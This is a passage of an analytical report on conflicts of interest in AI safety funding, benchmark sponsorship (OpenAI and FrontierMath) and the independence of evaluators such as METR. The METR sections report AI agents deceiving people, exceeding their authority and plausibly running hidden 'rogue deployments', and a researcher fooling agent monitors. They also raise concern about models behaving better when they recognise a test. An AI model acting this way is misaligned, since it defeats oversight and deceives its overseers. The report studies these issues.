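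Moskovitz's other wealth also complicates the profit explanation. He made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, competes with Anthropic and opposed SB 1047. If he still owns many Meta shares, donating to protect his investments would mean balancing the interests of two companies that often want different laws.

The record is more consistent with funders acting on conviction than with a plan to enrich Anthropic, but either motive could lead them to support the same policy. Someone who believes Anthropic is the most careful developer may sincerely think its success makes the world safer, and may therefore favour rules that suit it. A grantee who shares this belief would go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, as a paid advocate would.

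Grantees could also hold back criticism of Anthropic even if no donor wanted them to. A researcher who expects the company's staff to become major donors, for example, has a reason to soften criticism now. Detecting this would require comparing how grantees and similar unfunded groups responded when Anthropic and a competitor did much the same thing, such as weakening a safety commitment. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

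### How one sincere funder can narrow a field

A funder can limit what people study even without a financial interest. Suppose every donor rejects half of all good proposals because of its own tastes and blind spots. If one donor supplies all the money, half the good proposals fail. If four equal donors decide independently, the chance that all four reject a good proposal is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. But donors who share advisers tend to reject the same proposals, and if all four always agreed, half the good proposals would fail, as with a single donor.

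Coefficient is open about what it prefers to fund. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications. In September 2026 it invited proposals for new AI safety organisations, with potential funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Donors are entitled to specialise, and sorting many applications by hand would be expensive. But someone who wants to study AI's effect on wages or policing will have to find another funder, and few others can offer comparable sums.

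A donor's conviction can make this narrowing worse. A donor who is sure that catastrophe is the main danger will see the neglect of other subjects as good judgement, whereas a company that pays for a convenient study usually knows what an inconvenient one would show and might worry about being caught.

Other donors can fill some of the gaps. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects, including whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Research on that question continued because Longview and Macroscopic also fund it, but research on a subject with no other donor might have ended.

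Spreading decisions among more people helps less if the donors keep the final say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time evaluators (twelve in 2026), but the company that runs its process admitted that some applications the evaluators recommended did not go forward. In October the fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values" of the fund. A donor may reasonably refuse to support someone whose conduct it finds offensive, but because this decision was public, other applicants now know they can lose a grant over what they write online.

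Relying on one donor is risky even when the donor doesn't interfere. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a large source of money for effective altruism until it collapsed in 2022. Recipients of grants from its Future Fund then faced demands to return the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a donor who argues that this could not happen with donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. The argument seems right about past gifts, but future gifts would shrink if the share price fell. Transformer has a funding tie of its own, because its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, received 89% of its recorded income from Coefficient, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

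### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts this at $112 billion, based on the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at its IPO. The figure implies each founder owns about 1.3% of the company. An earlier report by Dina (2026), *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, put each stake at about 2%, so the total is approximate.

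The pledge's value also changes every day. By late November the company's value had fallen to about $1 trillion, according to Nolan, which would reduce the pledge to about $75 billion. That $37 billion drop is about 20 times what all 13 funders on Manifund's list combined expect to give in 2026.

The founders may not keep their pledge, or may spend most of the money on health or poverty. But if they gave a tenth of $75 billion to AI safety over ten years, that would be $750 million a year, nearly twice what Coefficient gave in 2025. Anthropic plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Employees also intend to donate, although many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

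This money would create a more direct conflict of interest than Moskovitz's investment does. He is an outside investor, whereas the founders run the company. Dina reports that they wanted to keep 50.1% of the votes after the listing. A think tank that received their money would be advising governments on how to regulate its donors, and its researchers would know that a law which cut Anthropic's profits would cut their future grants. The Next Web says the whole field will depend on the same handful of companies, whether the money comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets.

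Many new donors may follow Coefficient's advice, so their money may not make the field less dependent on it. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main channels for the new wealth. In Holman and Bruner's computer model, rewarding past productivity can reinforce an earlier funder's choices. The same could happen here, because newly rich donors who look for AI safety groups with a good record will find many that Coefficient built.

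In the same interview, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". If the founders' money went to people who advise regulators, it would raise the question of how far that principle applies to those advisers.

Some funders already refuse such money. Astralis, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees and says no single donor dominates its funding. It expects to give about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of Coefficient's figure. The founders could also treat their shares as Coefficient treats its new investments, giving them to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation and leaving AI policy to donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere. Policy groups would then have a weaker conflict of interest, but they would go without what may become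 the largest source of money in their field.

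## OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

A benchmark is a set of problems that researchers give to AI models to compare their abilities. Companies advertise their models' scores, and policy researchers use them to judge how fast AI is improving. A score means little if the model was trained on the answers, because it may repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. A developer that pays for a benchmark could therefore gain an advantage by getting a copy of the answers, even without influencing anyone's judgement.

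Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI paid for the work and owned the problems, but most people learned this only after the company announced a record score.

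### What Epoch and OpenAI disclosed

Epoch explained the terms in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. Epoch asked for that permission before the November release, but did not get it until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

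OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

The details came out in January through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data. He called Epoch's lack of openness a mistake and said that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. One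 contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check it and developers do not always notice what is in their training data.

Epoch's accounts differ on two points. Besiroglu implied that Epoch already had a set of problems hidden from OpenAI, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing one. The January statement supports Glazer. According to the same statement, the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, which fits Besiroglu's account only if the secret was the company's name. Epoch told some contributors, but not systematically.

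### Harm to contributors, readers and competitors

Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to email each other about the problems. This gave them good reason to think that no AI company would see their work, so they could not give informed consent to working for one. Had they known, some might have refused or charged more than they would charge a nonprofit. They were harmed even if OpenAI misused nothing, and disclosing the arrangement later could not undo that harm.

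Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" that raised questions about OpenAI's claims. Readers could not judge the o3 score properly. They needed to know that OpenAI held the answers and had marked its own model, as well as that it had supported the benchmark. Conference disclosure rules mostly cover funding, so they might not have revealed OpenAI's access to the answers or its role in the marking.

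OpenAI could also have gained an unfair advantage over its competitors. It could have trained models on the solutions, or repeatedly tested unfinished models on the problems to see which training methods worked best. Repeated testing would not break a promise not to train on the problems, and competitors, who had not seen the problems, could not do it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either.

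### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch's test differed from OpenAI's in at least three ways, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI exaggerated.

They used different models and different amounts of computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said the public version was a different model, "tuned for chat/product use". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the company got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do far more work on each problem.

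According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on the smaller set is 45 problems, and 10% on the larger set is 29. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. Publicising the higher score made o3 look better, but it is not a sign that OpenAI had trained the model on the answers.

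The matching score does not clear OpenAI either. Both tests relied heavily on problems the company owned, so training on the solutions could have raised both scores. To detect that, Epoch needed problems whose answers OpenAI had never had.

### How a held-out set works

A held-out set is a group of problems that the tester keeps from the developer. Suppose a benchmark has 100 visible problems and 50 held-out ones of the same difficulty, and a model can solve 20% of either without having seen the solutions. It should solve about 20 visible problems and 10 held-out ones. If the developer trains it on the visible solutions and it memorises 30 that it could not otherwise work out, it will solve 50 visible problems but still only 10 held-out ones. Its overall score doubles from 20% to 40%, but the gap between 50% on the visible problems and 20% on the held-out ones reveals the training.

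Epoch now publishes this comparison for some OpenAI models. It calls the original problems Tiers 1–3 and a later, harder set of 50 Tier 4. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and exclude the few problems Epoch has made public.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved, solutions visible to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
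|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, solved in at least one of two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, the opposite of what memorising would produce. But the visible problems may be harder, which would hide a modest advantage from seeing them. A comparison with a competitor's model would help. If, for example, a Google model solved 10% of the visible problems and 50% of the held-out ones, while an OpenAI model solved 25% and 50%, OpenAI's lead would be limited to the problems it could see.

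The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction expected if the model had trained on the answers, but is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be clearly more than chance. The safeguard can therefore detect extensive memorising but could easily fail to detect a small amount.

The economist Paul Romer raised a different objection in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, that OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. OpenAI could do this in Tiers 1–3, where Epoch withholds only solutions and OpenAI has the text of every problem. But it would have to do so deliberately, whereas a company could accidentally train on solutions it already has. In Tier 4, Epoch withholds both the text and the solutions of 20 problems, which answers the objection. Romer also predicted that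 OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently. Epoch tested it three months later, though on problems OpenAI owned.

Even fully hidden problems have to reach the model during a test, so a company could in principle recover them from its records. For this reason, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers. When Epoch tested a Google system in 2026, its staff entered the problems themselves and Google's developers did not see them, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

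A held-out set also cannot show whether a sponsor used the benchmark to choose its training methods. A model improved this way would do better on the held-out problems too, because it would be better at that kind of mathematics, but the sponsor would still have had a tool its competitors lacked.

### Epoch's new rules

In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders at release.

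Tier 4, which followed in July 2025, met only some of these standards. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding, but OpenAI again had exclusive access to most of the problems. This did not break Sevilla's promises, because OpenAI had commissioned the work before he made them.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, launched in July 2026, comes much closer. It consists of problems that no mathematician had solved, so there was no answer key to leak. Epoch AI owns the benchmark and sells access to the programs that check solutions. Its *About FrontierMath* says that anyone may buy access, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Equal access for a fee still favours companies that can afford it. Another version, *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoids this problem by using 68 publicly known questions. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models the same budget of $300 per problem and had a computer check the proofs.

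Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists the organization's funders and clients, and gives the size of nearly every large donation but not of company payments. The clients include Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Readers can see that OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and, in 2026, for a data audit and the checking programs, but not how much Epoch depends on the company. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that the original benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

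Epoch depends much more on Coefficient Giving, which has given it about $47.8 million, or 96% of the donations with published amounts. Through Coefficient Giving, Epoch has an indirect tie to Anthropic, whose models Epoch compares with OpenAI's. Epoch also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it could profit from good news about the industry it measures. It discloses these investments but doesn't name the companies.

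Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from correcting its errors. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the early o3 scores were less precise than they looked, regardless of who paid for the test. The errors could help to detect leaks, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the old answer key may have memorised it, although some wrong answers are easy mistakes to make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, so FrontierMath is now of little use for comparing the best models.

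### Contracts that hide the funder

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the problems secret, but that did not justify hiding who had paid for them. Under the confidentiality clause, Epoch could publish any score without OpenAI's review, but OpenAI could decide when readers would learn of its involvement. They could not learn of it until the company was about to announce its own score.

The clause was only partly to blame, because Epoch could have told every mathematician that an AI company was paying, but did not. It could also have refused the clause. Besiroglu said afterwards that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

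A later contract suggests that companies will sometimes accept such terms. When xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept full control over what it published. It reported that Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems and that technical errors affected 8 of the 48. One case cannot show that payment never influences Epoch, but xAI clearly did not buy a good score. Some evaluators, such as METR, avoid the issue by refusing payment from AI companies.

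Benchmark developers should name their funders before anyone agrees to contribute, much as an advocacy group should name its large donors when it asks for an endorsement. A company could still keep its plans private during negotiations. If OpenAI had refused to be named before contributors signed on, Epoch would have had to find another funder or build a smaller benchmark. It had already approached several other funders before it took OpenAI's money.

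## METR and the independence of AI evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. It is best known for estimating the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It also checks developers' arguments that their models are safe. Unlike Epoch AI, METR does not accept payment from companies whose models it tests, but both organizations need those companies' cooperation.

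### How METR pays for its work

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office.

METR cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, or gifts that those employees direct. As METR states it, the rule covers employees but not outside investors. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from these employees as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The new rule could cost METR a lot of money, since many Anthropic employees intend to give away shares.

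AI companies also let METR use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies bill for their models). Free use saves METR money much as a grant would, but METR doesn't disclose how much it is worth. In the fundraising appeal, METR listed free access among the reasons it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

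METR depends on AI companies more for access than for free tokens. It could buy tokens if a company stopped giving them away, but nobody sells access to an unreleased model or a developer's internal records. This dependence also limits what METR's employees can say. Under its confidentiality rules, METR tells them to comment on AI developers only from public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about which company is ahead except in official communication. The rules protect information that companies share in confidence, but they also keep some well-informed people out of public arguments about those companies.

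METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it cannot mitigate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's policy. Staff write down the full details of their potential conflicts and their contributions to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better test than asking staff whether they feel biased, because most people would say no. But METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and the wording covers people who worked on the assessment, not donors who paid for it.

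### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy that Anthropic provided. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better after recognising a test. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

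A second review, in spring 2026, was harsher. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

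Five of the 16 employees initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's staff thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the survey towards low risk, although they saw no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

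In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model was automating research. Readers who are suspicious that METR accepted the conclusion despite the inadequate evidence can check some of its stated reasons, including what people had managed to do with the model in the months it had been on sale.

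The terms of the second review allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and, because METR was still piloting its review process, to veto publication. Anthropic did neither. METR's staff could say publicly throughout that they were reviewing the report, so a veto would have been noticeable. But they wrote the review knowing that Anthropic could block it, and readers would be unable to detect any self-censorship.

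METR also published two versions of the review, one assessing Anthropic's report as it stood and the other allowing for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. The updated version omits two criticisms, including the one about the miscounted employee. METR recommends the original so readers can see which criticisms it dropped and why.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR, the companies could decide what non-public evidence of theirs it disclosed, but "had no editorial control".

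METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, summarises the findings. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

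A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to use the same tricks.

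A company can weaken a report like this by withholding permission to cite evidence, even if it doesn't edit the text. Suppose METR learned from internal logs that an agent had escaped its restrictions three times, and the company refused to let METR mention the logs. METR could still call an escape plausible, but readers would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the evidence.

### Working inside the companies

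Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares AI assessments with audits in older industries, where independent auditors draw extensively on non-public information, and concludes that even the best AI assessments fall short.

In September 2026 several companies promised to "embed" evaluators, giving them access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work there. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal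 AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project lasting only six weeks.

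Apollo's terms are the most detailed. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo explains that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

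| Assessment | Company's power to block publication | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's research-automation claims, spring 2026 | Full veto, which it did not use | Sensitive information (it withheld none) |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | None | Non-public evidence |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | None | Certain sensitive findings |
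| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo mentions none | Confidential information, and employees' unconfirmed statements |

METR said in its spring review that it wanted to end general vetoes, and it soon succeeded. The remaining review rights are narrower, although a company could interpret "sensitive" and "confidential" broadly.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. They also say that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or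 make any payment depend on its findings.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the research on company ties in social media studies, replied in November that many of the Forum's members are not meaningfully independent. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that create or support evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and has worked for OpenAI, the donor-advising group Longview Philanthropy and a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded those companies' inspectors through a charity.

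Some of METR's funding has indirect ties to Anthropic. METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has been financed since 2019 by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports METR, also invested in Anthropic, as did Jane Street, some of whose staff donate to METR. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but it says it has many supporters besides those it names. Its rule against gifts from AI company employees would not prevent any of these indirect ties.

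The staff connections are harder to interpret. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI complaining that it restricted his team's research, now works at METR. This is another link between METR and OpenAI, but his departure gives little reason to expect him to protect the company. METR argues that it needs people who might otherwise work for AI developers, because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Banning everyone with that background would remove some conflicts of interest, but also much of the necessary expertise.

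METR responds to doubts about its independence mainly by saying that it takes no company payments, refuses gifts from employees and discloses unresolved conflicts. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to add that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares. He replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that public trust depends on how independent evaluators look as well as how independent they are.

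He is right that passing money through a chain of donations does not remove the original donor's interest. But his map of ties cannot show influence, and neither could his count of ties in social media research. He calls the map "by no means exhaustive" and says he used AI extensively to draw it. The comparison with oil or tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies paid scientists to cast doubt on a danger, while many of METR's donors give because they believe AI is dangerous. If their money biases METR, it may make its staff too alarmed about AI.

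In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, people's trust fell most when a company supplied the data and could review the results, so the public might worry less about METR's donors than about Anthropic's right to redact METR's findings.

### What METR's findings suggest

METR's staff criticised Anthropic's survey and reported that they had fooled the company's monitors, which would be surprising if dependence on the companies had made METR lenient. These findings make it hard to describe METR as a mouthpiece for the companies, but they don't rule out leniency elsewhere, because METR might have written something harsher with a guaranteed right of access.

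But findings that AI companies dislike are poor evidence against bias from donors who fear AI. Evidence against that bias has to come from findings that would disappoint those donors. METR has produced some, including both of its judgements that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk. Its 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. This result was awkward for companies selling coding tools and for anyone who expected AI to speed up its own development soon. It is also one reason METR distrusted Anthropic's survey of its own employees.

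Favouritism towards Anthropic would be harder to detect, because the Frontier Risk Report's main conclusions cover four companies together. But METR has also published separate tests of the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers could remove the companies' names from these reports, as the passive-smoking study removed authors' names, and ask outside experts whether METR described similar weaknesses in similar terms. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but METR's work inside both companies should produce more.

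Funding METR clearly affects which AI risks get studied, and its donors know this when they give. METR concentrates on loss of control, and its staff say they lack the expertise to judge some other risks, such as biological weapons. Someone worried about discrimination or AI's effect on children will need a different evaluator, even if METR's reports are fair.

### Auditors paid by the companies

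Donations are unlikely to pay for regular inspection of every large AI developer. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Companies also hire and pay their own financial auditors, but US law limits the other services those auditors can sell to them.

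Anthropic had already hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards from the inside, and announced this on the day of the Forum's letter. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

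That relationship appears to break the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture could write an honest report, but doing so could damage a supplier whose product its staff use every day. Anthropic says that the money for the audit should come from a pool or from government, and that it is paying directly because neither source exists yet.

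### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The state required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

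The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

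Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with how widely emissions vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most reason to fear penalties once the regulator could see accurate figures.

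Because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random, they could conclude that it caused these changes, which the Cochrane team could not do for drug-company sponsorship. But they could not tell how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors, because every plant in the new system also got a randomly assigned auditor and the prospect of repeat checks. Auditors may have become honest because the plants no longer paid them, or because they feared being caught lying. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed further groups, such as one in which plants still chose their auditors but the pool paid them.

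The experiment also concerned physical measurements, which a second team can check by returning to the chimney and measuring again. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about Opus 4.6 and disagreed about how much it proved, and no instrument could have settled that disagreement. Repeat checks would work better for questions such as whether a monitor catches a particular trick.

### The Health Effects Institute

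Pooled money can also support research for decades. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston to study the harm done by vehicle emissions. Carmakers distrusted research by their regulator, and the public had as much reason to distrust research by carmakers. The agency and the industry agreed to split the cost about equally and leave the science to the institute.

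The institute has several safeguards against influence from its sponsors. An independent board governs it, and one committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing the projects, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with them. The institute publishes unwelcome results as well as reassuring ones and does not recommend regulations, so neither sponsor can use it to lobby.

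The arrangement faced a hard test in the 1990s, when two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the data, which included confidential health records. The institute, using money that came partly from carmakers, arranged for independent scientists to reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original results, strengthening the case for regulating vehicle pollution.

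This is one institution's history, and nobody can know what its scientists would have found with other funding. Either sponsor could have crippled the institute by withdrawing its funding. The institute may have lasted partly because each sponsor needed evidence that the other would accept.

### What a similar body for AI would need

Raising the money would probably be the easiest part of setting up a shared pool. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year. If each of the six companies in the White House agreement paid that much, the pool would receive $1.2 billion a year, almost three times what Coefficient Giving spent on catastrophic risks in 2025. A formula could set each company's share, for example based on its spending on computing, so that it could not pay less after a bad report.

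Tech Policy Press suggests the Frontier Model Forum could convene the companies and provide the first money for such a fund. That might get it started quickly, but the Forum's members are the developers the evaluators would assess. If they also ran the fund, they would control the evaluators' income jointly instead of separately. The Health Effects Institute had a government sponsor to balance the industry, but a government that wants its own AI companies to win may be a weak counterweight.

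The fund would also have to choose the evaluators. Random assignment might be difficult with six developers and only a few qualified organisations, some of which would have to recuse themselves. Accenture, for example, could not fairly evaluate Anthropic while relying on its coding tool. Even so, a developer that could not pick its evaluator would have less chance to reward a lenient one. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, as in Gujarat.

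Access would be harder to secure than money. Scientists can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but they cannot examine an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission. A guaranteed income would help METR little if Anthropic or OpenAI could still end its access after an unwelcome report. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors, but those inspectors have legal authority to work at power plants and do not need the owners' permission. AI evaluators would need a similar legal right of access, or at least a contract that a company could not cancel because it disliked the findings.

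Someone would also have to act on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions about developing AI. In Gujarat, auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the plants. The White House agreement is voluntary, so a developer could receive an honest, alarming audit and carry on as before.

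## Tarbell fellows and grant-funded AI reporting

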